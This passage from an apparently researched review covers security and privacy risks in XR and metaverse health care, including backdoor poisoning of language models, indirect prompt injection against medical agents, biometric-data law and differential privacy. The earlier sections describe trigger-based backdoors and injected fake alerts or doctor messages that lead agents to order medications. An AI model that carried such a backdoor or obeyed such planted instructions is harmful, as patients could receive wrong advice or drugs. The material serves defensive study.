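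Poisoning can also happen later, when a developer adapts a finished model to medical work. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, harmful drug advice became more common as the number of poisoned examples grew, while scores on three medical question sets stayed level. Such question sets measure medical knowledge, which a poisoned model can keep while giving bad advice in the cases the attacker chose.

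### How few samples are enough

It would be reassuring if large datasets diluted poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that they do not, at least for a simple backdoor. They trained 72 general language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 100, they did not. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoned share was

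$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \times 10^9} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

Abtahi and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude from 41 earlier studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare models regardless of dataset size. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried to plant a backdoor in a model that acts as an agent. The poisoned text made up 0.01% of a 100-billion-token dataset, roughly twenty times the amount Souly and colleagues used, but the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after all stages of training. Models probably learn to produce gibberish more easily than to take a specific harmful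 action. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three kinds of backdoor failed completely in a model that answers questions about images when 0.1% of its training examples were poisoned.

So neither a count nor a percentage is safe to rely on. XR datasets are small enough that an attacker could corrupt a high percentage of the data with little effort. In Cui's trial, 1% would have been about five sessions, or a quarter of one patient's treatment, though nobody has tested whether corrupting so few recordings could plant a backdoor.

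Inspecting samples one at a time may also mislead. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that some poisoned examples failed to create a backdoor alone but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task. If a model trains only on recordings with the three taps, all labelled as recovered, it may learn to call everybody recovered. If the training data also includes clean recordings with low scores, the model can learn to associate the taps with recovery.

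### Does adversarial training remove backdoors?

Letafati and Otoum recommend adversarial training and call it an empirically strong defence against backdoors. Their experiment tested only noise added to protect privacy, using breast-cancer records, so evidence for the claim about backdoors has to come from other work.

In a small experiment in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), adversarial training reduced backdoor success from 100% to between 0% and 5%. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, ran a broader test on everyday photographs and got mixed results. The usual form of adversarial training limits the change to each pixel. With changes of up to 12/255, a backdoor triggered by a small patch still worked every time, and accuracy on clean images had fallen to about 80%. At 16/255 the backdoor stopped working,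 but accuracy was down to about 70%.

Shifting pixels around during training worked much better against the patch, presumably because it distorts the patch's shape. It did not work well against a faint pattern blended over the whole image, which the usual method handled easily. Since a defender does not know the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined the two methods. They compared the combination with other defences, averaged over seven backdoors:

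| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Combined adversarial training | 81.6% | 2.4% |
| Repairing the model afterwards with trusted clean data | 88.2% | 7.8% |
| Training with differential privacy | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The recommendation therefore holds only if the alterations used in training resemble the trigger, and following it here lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points. A clinic with some recordings it trusts might do better to repair the model after training. To counter the three-tap trigger, a developer might try stretching and shifting the movements in time. But a rehabilitation score partly measures slowness and hesitation, so this could make the score less accurate as well as disrupt the trigger.

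### Checking the data and the clinics

Anomaly detection looks for poisoned samples before anyone uses the model. One method, activation clustering, splits the training samples that share a label into two groups by the network's internal values. If one group is much smaller, it may be the poisoned one. On Tamang's X-rays, the method caught at least 99.5% of poisoned images on average and raised no false alarms on unpoisoned data.

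Tamang's program caught none of the poisoned images in a set of everyday photographs with 10% poisoned, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. This is probably because the program ignores any group larger than 35% of a class, to avoid flagging clean data. The attack had added 5,000 images to the 5,000 genuine ones in the attacker's chosen class, so half the class was poisoned. An attacker who poisons more data can therefore be harder to catch. In rehabilitation data, poisoned records could exceed the 35% limit if few patients have genuinely earned a high score.

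People do not reliably catch poisoned medical text either. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) asked two doctoral candidates in medicine to find the poisoned texts among 200. Their average F1 score was 0.09 when two texts were poisoned and 0.49 when 20 were. Checking the model's answers automatically looks more promising. Alber and colleagues compared answers with a database of established medical relations. This method caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, although roughly a fifth of its alarms were false.

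Data provenance is a record of where each sample came from and who changed it. It is mainly useful after corrupted data is discovered, because the clinic can then remove everything from that source and retrain the model. It cannot show that a technician with a valid login entered a false label.

In federated learning, the server can combine the clinics' updates using a method that resists extreme values, such as the median, instead of the mean. Suppose five clinics send 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 5.00 for the same weight. The mean is 1.08, almost entirely because of the last clinic, while the median is 0.11. A careful attacker would send a less conspicuous value, such as 0.13, and repeat it every round.

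The clinic that sent the unusual number may be honest. If four clinics treat sports injuries and one treats strokes, the stroke clinic's updates will look odd, and taking the median will tend to discard them, although its patients most need the model to learn from their data. *PoCQ* (2026) describes this as a gap in existing defences, which penalise honest hospitals for having different patients. Robust averaging also conflicts with secure aggregation, which protects patients' records by giving the server only the total of the updates. The server cannot calculate a median from that total, so a poisoned update is harder to find.

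### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching a patient's record or ordering a drug. A virtual nurse could be an agent with a face and a voice. The model receives its task and the documents it consults as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts to follow as instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document that the agent will read. The attacker does not need to interact with the agent or know how it works. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes this risk as often more pressing than data poisoning for tools already in use.

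Chang and colleagues tested planted instructions on MedAgentBench, a simulated health-record system with 300 tasks and realistic profiles of 100 patients. They altered the system's replies to the agent's requests by adding either a fake clinical alert or a message that appeared to come from a senior doctor. Both contained an instruction to order a medication before continuing the task.

Chang and colleagues tested five GPT models, charting the success rates and describing the pattern in words. Both the fake alert and the fake doctor seriously disrupted GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano, and often led the agents to follow the planted instruction. GPT-5-mini remained more useful. GPT-5.1 resisted the fake alert better than the fake doctor, so a model's resistance to one disguise doesn't reliably predict its resistance to another. The attacker in this test could change what the record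 system returned, but a hospital's records also contain text from many outside sources. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), for example, reports hiding instructions in free-text fields and in the descriptive data attached to X-rays.

Rates on newer models depend heavily on the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% succeeded, depending on the model. The tasks were not medical, and the attackers could see the whole conversation, which would help them. Still, a low rate per attempt gives limited comfort. If attempts were independent, 200 tries at 0.5% would succeed at least once with probability

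$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63.$$

In the competition, a model's family and training also mattered more than its general ability. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested medical agents running GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found a later model that completed clinical tasks better but resisted manipulation less. In the medical tests, instructions typed directly by the user generally manipulated the agents more effectively than hidden ones. A virtual therapist therefore also needs protection from manipulation by its patient, or by someone who picks up the patient's headset.

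### Second opinions and other defences

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested whether several agents discussing a case would catch a planted instruction, using 591 questions from US medical licensing exams. They inserted into each patient record one passage arguing for a wrong answer, and counted how often a correct decision changed to that answer. They used two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and two systems of cooperating agents, MDAgents and MedAgents.

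| System | No defence | Best existing defence | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| Qwen in MDAgents | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen in MedAgents | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama alone | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| Llama in MDAgents | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

Discussion among the agents helped Qwen a little and made Llama worse. The agents all read the same altered record, so they tend to make the same mistake and then agree with each other. In one case, a note that claimed expert consensus changed the advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive medication to reassurance.

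Most existing defences look for text that gives the model an order, but this note reads like an ordinary clinical opinion. A Llama model trained to resist injection did little better, with 54.7% of attacks succeeding in MDAgents. Its accuracy without an attack was also lower, at 61.9% instead of 81.4%.

Sakib and colleagues found that a model that had followed a planted passage rejected it 84% to 89% of the time when asked to check it against the patient's symptoms and test results. Their new defence therefore separates the findings in a record from the opinions, checks each opinion against the findings alone, removes the opinions that fail and asks for another decision. When there was no attack, the defence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Because the method relies on the findings being genuine, a clinic would still have to protect its test results from tampering.

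An immersive assistant can take input from the user's surroundings as well as from medical records. In *Evil Vizier*, Zhang, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) attacked language-model assistants on the Quest 3, HoloLens 2, Ray-Ban Meta glasses and an Android system. Their attacker supplies a software library that an app's developer includes without knowing it is malicious. The library cannot stop a genuine question from reaching the language model, but it can add to the question or change the virtual scene around it. In one demonstration, instructions planted in the scene affected an assistant that checks its surroundings automatically. Another demonstration altered the physical surroundings. The demonstrations showed that the attacks work, but they did not involve patients or measure success rates for a clinic.

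A virtual therapist in a group session would likewise take in what other participants say, write or place in the room. The safest design treats all of this input as untrusted and limits what the agent can do. If a virtual nurse can only draft medication orders for a clinician to approve, a planted instruction produces a suspicious draft that the clinician can reject before the patient receives the drug. That protection is weaker for a therapist avatar, because its words reach the patient directly and can themselves do harm.

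## Use of biometric and behavioural data without permission

A therapist avatar also collects what the patient says, and the company that runs it may want to use this data for something other than therapy. Using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for is called secondary use. The patient may even have accepted a document that allows it.

### From treatment to advertising

A patient who wants to start an exercise may have to accept a single privacy policy that covers research, product improvement and sharing with partners. If a data-sharing setting is on by default, he agrees to it by not turning it off. App developers also use ready-made code from other companies, for example to count users or measure whether an advertisement worked. In a therapy app, that code can send data to the company that made it.

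The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has pursued online therapy companies for sharing clients' data without permission. In 2023 BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after promising clients privacy and then giving Facebook, Snapchat and others their email addresses and information from a health questionnaire for advertising. Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million in 2024 after its tracking code passed on data about nearly 3.2 million people. Neither case involved headsets, but the FTC's reasoning also applies to VR therapy. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FTC considers even a BetterHelp subscriber's email address to be health information, because it implies that the person is seeking care. A username in a VR programme for combat trauma would reveal at least as much about the person's health.

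Voice assistants could accidentally record a few sentences of a therapy session. Meta's headset privacy policy (2025) lists background sound and mistaken activations among the voice data the company processes. Depending on the user's settings, people and software review stored conversations with Meta's assistant to train speech recognition.

Insurers already handle similar data from other sources. MetLife's *WA My Health My Data Policy* lists heart rate, sleep and physical activity among the kinds of data it may have collected about people in Washington State. The list does not show that MetLife uses these data to set prices. Meta's contract with developers forbids them to use data from its platform to disadvantage people because of a disability or medical condition, but it would not bind an insurer that got its data elsewhere.

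A company that fails can also pass its users' data to a new owner. The genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025 and sold its customers' data along with the business. Meta's *Washington and Nevada Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* (2024) lists new owners and law enforcement among the possible recipients of health data. Police may therefore be able to request a patient's recordings from the headset maker instead of the clinic. In its terms for headsets that organisations manage centrally, Meta (2025) promises reasonable efforts to notify the organisation of such a request where the law allows, but does not promise to notify the patient.

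### Agreeing to the unknown

Clearer consent forms would help with some of this, but a clinic cannot tell patients what a future model will infer from their data. If a patient agreed in 2020 to let a clinic keep his headset's motion-sensor readings, his therapist could have explained that they record how his head moves. Neither of them could have known that Ye and colleagues would estimate blood pressure from such readings five years later.

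Refusing to share data may not protect a patient. FaceReader's network learned to recover a person's breathing and pulse entirely from other people's data. If enough patients agree to share recordings with known diagnoses, a company can train a model on them and apply it to a patient who refused, as long as the company receives that patient's motion data for another reason. It usually will, because a headset cannot work without motion data. If a patient agrees and later withdraws consent, deleting the recordings does not remove what a model has already learned from them.

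People are also less free to refuse consent in a clinic than in a shop. A stroke patient may accept any terms if he thinks refusing would mean losing his therapy.

One response is to ask patients for consent again before each new use of their data. This informs them, but patients who get requests every month may stop reading them. Another is to forbid particular uses regardless of what the patient has signed. That looks more promising for the worst cases, because a patient doesn't need to understand machine learning to understand a promise that no insurer will see his recordings. But a fixed list of forbidden uses will miss harms nobody has thought of.

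### What audits of headset apps found

Researchers can check some of the promises in privacy policies against what apps do. *OVRseen* (2021) captured the network traffic of 140 popular apps for Oculus headsets, the line now called Meta Quest, and compared it with the apps' policies. The policies did not properly disclose about 70% of the data flows. The researchers could not decrypt most of the traffic from the Oculus platform itself, so the audit provides much more evidence about app developers than about the headset maker.

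*AUTOVR* (2025) used a program that operates an app's controls automatically to trigger more of the app's behaviour. Among 44 apps that had privacy policies and sent data out, it found 170 cases in which the policy omitted the type of data sent. Most of the undisclosed data was ordinary technical information, including hardware details in 50 cases. Eight cases involved the user's movement, two the play area and one the distance between the pupils.

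In the largest of the three audits, *A Multi-Store Privacy Measurement of Virtual Reality App Ecosystem*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 6,565 apps from five stores and found that 21.5% had no valid privacy policy. Almost a third of the policies they found were not specific to VR, often because a developer had reused one written for a console or PC game. They examined code instead of traffic, searching the program files of free apps in two stores for commands or settings that give access to body, face, eye or hand data, and checked whether the policy mentioned it.

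| Store | Apps analysed | Apps whose policy did not match their data use |
|---|---|---|
| Oculus | 365 | 64 (17.5%) |
| Pico | 437 | 80 (18.3%) |

These rates measure poor disclosure. Code that can read a patient's gaze may never send it anywhere, and the method could also miss data that an app collects in other ways. The software used to read the policies also misread three of the 20 that the researchers checked by hand. Even policies that did mention the data often used vague terms such as "sensor data", from which a patient would learn very little.

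All three audits covered apps from public stores. An app that a clinic prescribes may protect data better, but the clinic would have to run a similar check to find out.

### What headset makers allow themselves

According to Meta's *Hand and Body Privacy Notice* (2025), the headset deletes images of the hands and body as soon as it has processed them, but keeps the estimates of pose and body proportions that software derives from them for longer. For users outside Illinois and Texas, Meta stores these estimates on its servers to fix tracking problems, separates them from the user's account after 45 days and keeps them for up to a year. Crash logs can also contain recent pose data.

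Meta argues that this information "is not unique to you" because many people share the same estimated hand size. That is true of a single measurement, but the system that picked out Beat Saber players from more than 50,000 others used sequences of head and hand positions, without camera images. If Meta keeps poses in sequence, separating them from an account does not make them anonymous.

Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025) states that the Quest Pro deletes images of the user's eyes but may send estimates of gaze direction to Meta's servers, for example to animate an avatar. If the user agrees, other companies' apps can also receive these estimates and handle them under their own policies. Meta's *Natural Facial Expressions Privacy Notice* (2025) describes a similar process that turns images of the face into generic expressions such as a broad smile. Apple is stricter about gaze on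 its Vision Pro, where apps receive what the user selects but not where they looked beforehand.

Whether Meta could use any of this for advertising has been in dispute since the Quest Pro came out. Android Authority's *Meta may use the Quest Pro's eye-tracking to serve ads* (2022) warned that it could, if users agreed to share additional data. Meta's current policy clearly allows advertising based on activity, which includes the apps a person downloads and how long they use them. Use of a phobia app could therefore reveal a person's condition without any analysis of movement. The policy is less clear about movement and gaze. It describes using tracking data to run and improve the features, but a general clause allows Meta to use information from headsets for purposes including advertising. This wording is not evidence that Meta selects advertisements based on how people move.

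### A clinic with a consumer headset

Suppose a clinic lends a stroke patient a Quest 3 for exercises at home, and Meta receives data on the patient's hand and body poses. The clinic probably bought the ordinary consumer model, because Meta (2026) stopped selling its business headsets in February. It will, however, support existing customers of its management service until January 2030.

Meta's terms for commercial use of ordinary headsets are poorly suited to clinics (Meta, 2025). Meta applies its own privacy policies to the data, states that it did not design the products for hospital or medical care, and forbids any use that would put additional legal requirements on Meta. A clinic also cannot simply pass one login from patient to patient, because under the hand and body notice, other people may use tracking through an account only if they have enabled it on their own accounts or if the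 account holder is their legal representative.

The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, providers that bill electronically, and "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. The clinic is almost certainly covered. In its terms for managed headsets, Meta states that it is not a business associate and that the service is not HIPAA compliant, and it tells customers not to submit legally protected information. A contractor's status depends on what it does for the clinic, so this disclaimer does not settle whether Meta is a business associate. But when Meta stores poses to repair its own tracking software, it is working mainly for itself.

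Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a clinic generally needs a patient's signed authorisation before it gives identifiable health data to an outside company for that company's own purposes. It is less clear whether the clinic is disclosing data when a headset sends it to Meta automatically. In 2022 the US health department said that hospitals disclose patient data when tracking code on their websites sends it to technology companies. In 2024 a federal court in Texas struck down part of that guidance, for visits to public web pages. A treatment session is more like a page that a patient logs in to, so a cautious clinic would assume that HIPAA applies.

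HIPAA no longer protects data once it passes to a company outside the law's scope. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers part of this gap. Amendments in effect since July 2024 make clear that many health apps outside HIPAA must notify users of a breach, and that sharing users' data without authorisation counts as a breach.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act goes further. It took effect for most companies in March 2024 and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *State General Privacy Law Tracker*, covers those that do business in the state or aim products at its consumers. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010* defines "collect" to include inferring or deriving health data. The Act also covers health information extrapolated from other data, including by machine learning, according to a clause reproduced by the law firm Perkins Coie. If Meta inferred from the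 patient's poses that he had had a stroke, that inference would therefore count as health data. Selling it would require his signed authorisation, according to the Washington State Legislature (2023).

The Washington act exempts data that HIPAA already protects, so the same recording could fall under HIPAA at the clinic and under the act at Meta. Verily, a health company owned by Alphabet, excludes most of the health data it handles from its *Washington Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* (2024) because HIPAA or research rules govern that data.

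The act's exception for necessary data may be its weak point, because a company does not need separate consent for data it must have to provide what the consumer asked for. Meta relies on this exception, and lists product improvement, business analytics and marketing messages among the purposes that may be reasonably necessary. If courts accept this broad reading, the consent requirement will protect patients much less than its wording suggests.

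Illinois has the best-known biometric law, and people can sue under it without showing harm beyond the violation itself. An amendment in August 2024 limited each person to one award for repeated scans by the same company. The law also excludes information captured from a patient in a health-care setting, and federal judges have applied that exclusion to websites where shoppers try on glasses virtually. The stroke patient would probably have no claim in Illinois. Meta's decision not to store poses from Illinois may owe more to its past settlements over face recognition, which cost it $650 million in Illinois and $1.4 billion in Texas.

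Newer state laws protect neural data. California's law covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. It might therefore cover the muscle signals from a hand frame like Cui's, which reflect nerve activity, but not inferences about a patient's mental state from head movements. Colorado's law applies only to neural data used for identification. Connecticut's, in force since July 2026, covers only the central nervous system, which would exclude the hand frame's muscle signals. Montana has added neural data to its genetic-privacy law.

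In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would bind both the clinic and Meta. It prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as providing care or explicit consent. Meta's use of data to repair its tracking software does not fit the first exception very well. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the special protection extends to data from which sensitive facts can be inferred. In 2019 it held that a website with a Facebook button shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook. A clinic that chooses a headset that sends data to its maker could be in a similar position.

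In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for a company that could not reasonably identify the person it relates to. A company that holds movement recordings without names could benefit from that change.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A headset that detects a patient's anxiety during exposure therapy does not need that exception, because the clinic is not the patient's workplace. A hospital that used the same detector on surgeons training in VR would need the exception, which the Commission's guidance does not extend to general monitoring of stress at work. The act does not treat pain or fatigue as emotions, so these rules do not cover a model that uses them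 to decide when a patient needs a rest.

Emotion recognition that the EU AI Act permits is still classed as high-risk, so it is subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The postponement would not affect the separate duty to tell people that such a system is operating.

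### Is movement biometric data?

Much of the clinic's case depends on how a law defines biometric data, and the definitions differ.

| Law | What counts as biometric | The patient's hand and body poses |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Scans of the retina, iris, hand or face geometry; fingerprints; voiceprints | Probably not, unless hand tracking is a scan of hand geometry |
| Washington | Bodily or behavioural data that identifies a consumer, alone or with other data; names gait patterns | Yes, if they can identify him |
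| GDPR | Bodily or behavioural data that allows or confirms unique identification | Possibly, but special protection as biometric data applies only if someone uses them to identify him |
| EU AI Act | Data from technical processing of bodily or behavioural traits | Probably, even if they cannot identify him |

Those who want a narrow definition of biometric data can point out that a headset records movement to draw the next frame, not to identify anyone, and that recognition gets much worse when the activity changes or months pass. If every trace that might identify someone were biometric, almost all VR apps would need special consent forms, and patients would learn to click through them. Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Prevent Biometric Data Leakage in the Immersive Technologies Domain*, note that many existing definitions are narrow, covering only certain physical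 traits or only data used for authentication. They regard this as a gap in protection.

The argument for a broad definition is that the patient's risk depends on what the data can reveal, not on why the company collected it. A purpose test also lets a company store movement data for years as ordinary data and later decide to identify people with it. Washington's definition avoids this, but its reach is uncertain. BCLP, another law firm, calls it quite a bit broader than the definitions in other laws and notes that regulators and courts may not adopt the broadest readings.

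The broad view seems better suited to long recordings of head and hands than to an isolated hand-size estimate.

A clinic's recording of a stroke exercise is health data because it is about a patient's treatment, even if nobody could recognise him from the movement alone. The same reach for a virtual cup in a consumer game reveals nothing definite about health until someone analyses it. Meta's copy of the clinic's data is harder to classify because it may include the pose data and a record of which app was running, but not the diagnosis.

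### The case for sharing with researchers

Strict rules on secondary use could also hurt patients. Models trained on healthy volunteers may fail on patients, and developers cannot correct this without patients' recordings. Ford and colleagues see a further benefit for psychiatry, because a virtual world can measure social behaviour as it happens and record what the person was doing at the time, which a phone can miss. This detail would also make the recordings valuable to advertisers.

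A clinic that removes patients' names from recordings of their movement in VR may still not be allowed to share them. HIPAA lets a clinic share data freely after removing 18 kinds of identifier. The list does not mention movement, but it includes biometric identifiers and any other unique identifying characteristic, so a clinic could reasonably decide either way on whether a twenty-minute recording counts. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small, but that is hard to judge while recognition methods keep improving.

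The EU has chosen to control how health data is used. Under its European Health Data Space, researchers and companies will be able to apply, mostly from March 2029, to analyse health data inside a secure system from which they cannot remove individual records. Permitted purposes include scientific research and training algorithms for care. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising or to set insurance premiums. Patients can opt out, but the system does not ask for their consent first. These bans would rule out two of the uses a stroke patient has most reason to fear, but his recordings would remain available for purposes that neither he nor his therapist can yet foresee.

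## Privacy protections and what they cost

Legal limits on the use of patient data protect patients only if the companies that hold the data obey those limits. Technical protections reduce what the data can reveal, usually by adding random noise or removing detail, but a model or a therapist may need that detail.

### What epsilon means

A clinic that publishes an average or shares a trained model may reveal a little about each patient whose record went into it. Differential privacy limits how much. Let $D$ be the clinic's records and $D'$ the same records with one replaced. A method $M$ that includes some randomness is differentially private if, for every set of possible results $S$,

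$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Under differential privacy, replacing one record can make a result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection.

*Going Incognito in the Metaverse* (2022) applies differential privacy to yes-or-no facts about a headset user through randomised response, in which the headset sometimes sends the wrong answer. At an epsilon of 1, it would send the right answer 73% of the time and the wrong one 27%. A colour-blind user's headset would then be about 2.7 ($e^1$) times as likely to report "colour-blind" as anyone else's.

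The factor grows very quickly. Suppose an attacker starts out 50% sure that a model's training data included a certain patient. Ignoring $\delta$, these are the limits on what the attacker can learn from the model:

| Epsilon | Factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Greatest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 28 | 1.4 trillion | Practically 100% |

These are worst cases, and a real attack may be much less effective. The guarantee also covers only what the patient's own record adds, so a company could still estimate his illness with a model trained on other people's data.

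The noise needed depends on how much one person's data can change the result. Suppose patients' reach varies from 40 to 80 centimetres. One patient can change the average for 1,000 patients by at most 0.04 centimetres, so at an epsilon of 1 the usual method adds noise averaging 0.04 centimetres. For the 24 patients in Cui's trial, the noise averages 1.7 centimetres. In local differential privacy, each headset adds the noise to its own patient's reach before sending it. Patients then do not have to trust the server, but the noise averages 40 centimetres, which makes the measurement useless.

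### Breast-cancer models from twenty virtual clinics

Letafati and Otoum tested differential privacy for metaverse health care on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin dataset, which is unrelated to headsets. They used 683 complete records, each with nine scores from 1 to 10 and a benign or malignant label. (Their class counts, 458 and 241, total 699, so the counts probably include incomplete records.) Up to 20 simulated clinics trained a shared model through federated learning.

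Before uploading its model in each round, a clinic scales the parameters down if their overall size exceeds a limit $B$, then adds noise. The server may add more noise to the average. Letafati and Otoum (2023), in *Global Differential Privacy for Distributed Metaverse Healthcare Systems*, a companion paper, set the standard deviation of each clinic's noise at

$$\sigma = \frac{c\,E}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{2B}{m},$$

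where $m$ is the number of records in the smallest clinic, $E$ is the number of rounds in which an attacker may see the clinic's model, and $c$ depends on $\delta$.

Accuracy rose with epsilon and then levelled off. With 20 clinics, an epsilon of 28 or 30 gave almost the same accuracy as 50, so Letafati and Otoum suggest those values to improve privacy with little loss of accuracy. In the companion paper, the model was 85% accurate at an epsilon of 20, compared with 95% for a model trained on all the records in one place without noise, so it made three times as many wrong diagnoses. A model that labelled every tumour benign would be about 65% accurate.

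The formal guarantee at these settings provides almost no protection. At an epsilon of 28, a result can be 1.4 trillion times as likely with a patient's real record as with a different one, and at 30 the factor is about 11 trillion. Neither guarantee supports the companion paper's statement that a malicious party cannot infer private information from the models that clinics upload.

A large epsilon can be an artefact of how researchers calculate it. Letafati and Otoum calculate it per record, adding up the epsilon of each round. This overstates the total when there are many rounds. For example, with 28 rounds and a $\delta$ of 1 in 100,000, a tighter method would give an epsilon of about 5 for the same noise. But Letafati and Otoum do not report $\delta$, so readers cannot redo the calculation.

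The noise could instead be too weak for the stated epsilon, because the formula assumes that a clinic's model is the average of models trained on each record separately, which is not how training generally works. The noise is too weak if one unusual record can move the model further than $2B/m$. Letafati and Otoum did not attack the shared models, which would have given some idea of the protection in practice.

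### Small clinics and rare patients

Reducing epsilon from 28 to 1 in this scheme would require 28 times as much noise. Each clinic would need 28 times as many records to keep the noise at its old level. If the clinics divided the data evenly, that would be about 950 records each instead of 34, and few XR clinics have that many patients.

A per-record guarantee also protects XR patients less than it seems to, because a patient who attends a dozen sessions produces a dozen recordings. In the breast-cancer data, a record roughly corresponds to a patient. If epsilon is 1 for each XR recording, it can be as weak as 12 for the patient, which means that including the patient's data could change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to $e^{12}$, or about 163,000. A clinic that buys a "differentially private" model should ask whether epsilon covers a recording or a person.

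Neural networks usually get their protection during training. For each record $i$ in a batch of $n$, the software computes the gradient $g_i$, shortens it to a maximum length $C$ if necessary, and adds noise to the total:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \text{noise}\right).$$

Limiting each recording's influence and adding noise during training tends to hurt patients with rare conditions. Suppose a batch has 1,000 recordings, 10 of them from patients with an unusual movement disorder. If each recording can push the model by at most 1 unit and the noise is typically 5 units, the noise is tiny compared with the combined push of the other 990 recordings but half as large as the greatest possible push from those 10. The model also tends to make its largest errors on unusual patients, so their gradients are the most likely to be shortened. Yet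 models memorise rare cases most easily, so the patients who most need the protection may lose the most accuracy from it, while overall accuracy hardly changes.

### A private motion-sickness detector

Kundu, Ahmed and Hoque (2025), in *PrivateXR*, tested these methods on headset data. Their main experiment used eye, head and body-signal recordings from 30 people in five VR scenes, and a model that rated motion sickness on four levels. They ran an attack to recognise people from their sensor data and a membership inference attack on the model.

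They could add noise to the sensor data, train the model privately, or do both. These are the results for their most accurate network at an epsilon of 5:

| Protection | Person recognised | Membership attack score | Sickness rated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 85% | 96% |
| Noisy sensor data | 14% | 71% | 94% |
| Private training | 48% | 54% | 94% |
| Both | 14% | 43% | 94% |

Private training did not prevent the attack from recognising people, because the attack uses the recordings, not the model. A clinic that shares headset data therefore cannot protect it by training its own model privately. Even with noisy data, the attack recognised people about four times as often as random guessing among 30 people would.

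Random guessing about membership would score 50%. At 43%, the attack was wrong slightly more often than right, so an attacker who noticed could reverse its answers and score 57%, which is still far below 85%. The measured protection was much better than the formal guarantee at an epsilon of 5, which would allow an attacker to be nearly certain of membership.

The protections reduced accuracy slightly for motion sickness but more for other tasks. With both protections, accuracy fell from 94% to 90% for recognising emotions and from 98% to 92% for recognising what a viewer was doing. The researchers split each dataset at random into training and test sets. Unless they kept each person's data together, the same people appeared in both sets, and results might be less accurate for a new patient.

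Kundu and colleagues then tried adding noise only to the quarter of the features that most influenced the model, nearly all of them from eye tracking. This roughly halved the computing time and gave 97% accuracy, slightly higher than with no protection. Noise is unlikely to have improved the model, so differences of a point or two probably mean little. The recognition rate stayed at 14%, but the paper does not report whether the attacker retrained on the noisy data. An attacker who knew which features had noise could concentrate on the other three-quarters.

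The researchers also built the detector into a headset, with a menu for choosing the privacy level, and 12 volunteers tried it on a virtual roller coaster. At each setting, at least 80% enjoyed the ride, although most found that the highest level made it less enjoyable. The study did not compare the detector's ratings with how sick the riders felt, a comparison that matters more than enjoyment for a patient who relies on the software to relieve sickness.

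### Where to protect a motion stream

Noise in a sickness detector's input does not have to change what anyone sees, but an avatar or a therapist may depend on the motion itself. Ibragimov and colleagues sorted 50 papers on protecting XR motion data by where the protection acts:

| Where it acts | Papers | Who still receives the original motion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sensors record it | 3 | Nobody |
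| Before apps and other users receive it | 27 | The headset maker |
| Before someone releases stored recordings | 20 | The headset maker, and any app or user who was there at the time |

Protecting recordings before release is easiest, because the software can take hours to process the whole recording. Protection during a session has to work within milliseconds, since even a slight delay can make the wearer sick. It also has to alter each movement without data on the movements that follow, while an attacker can study the whole session afterwards.

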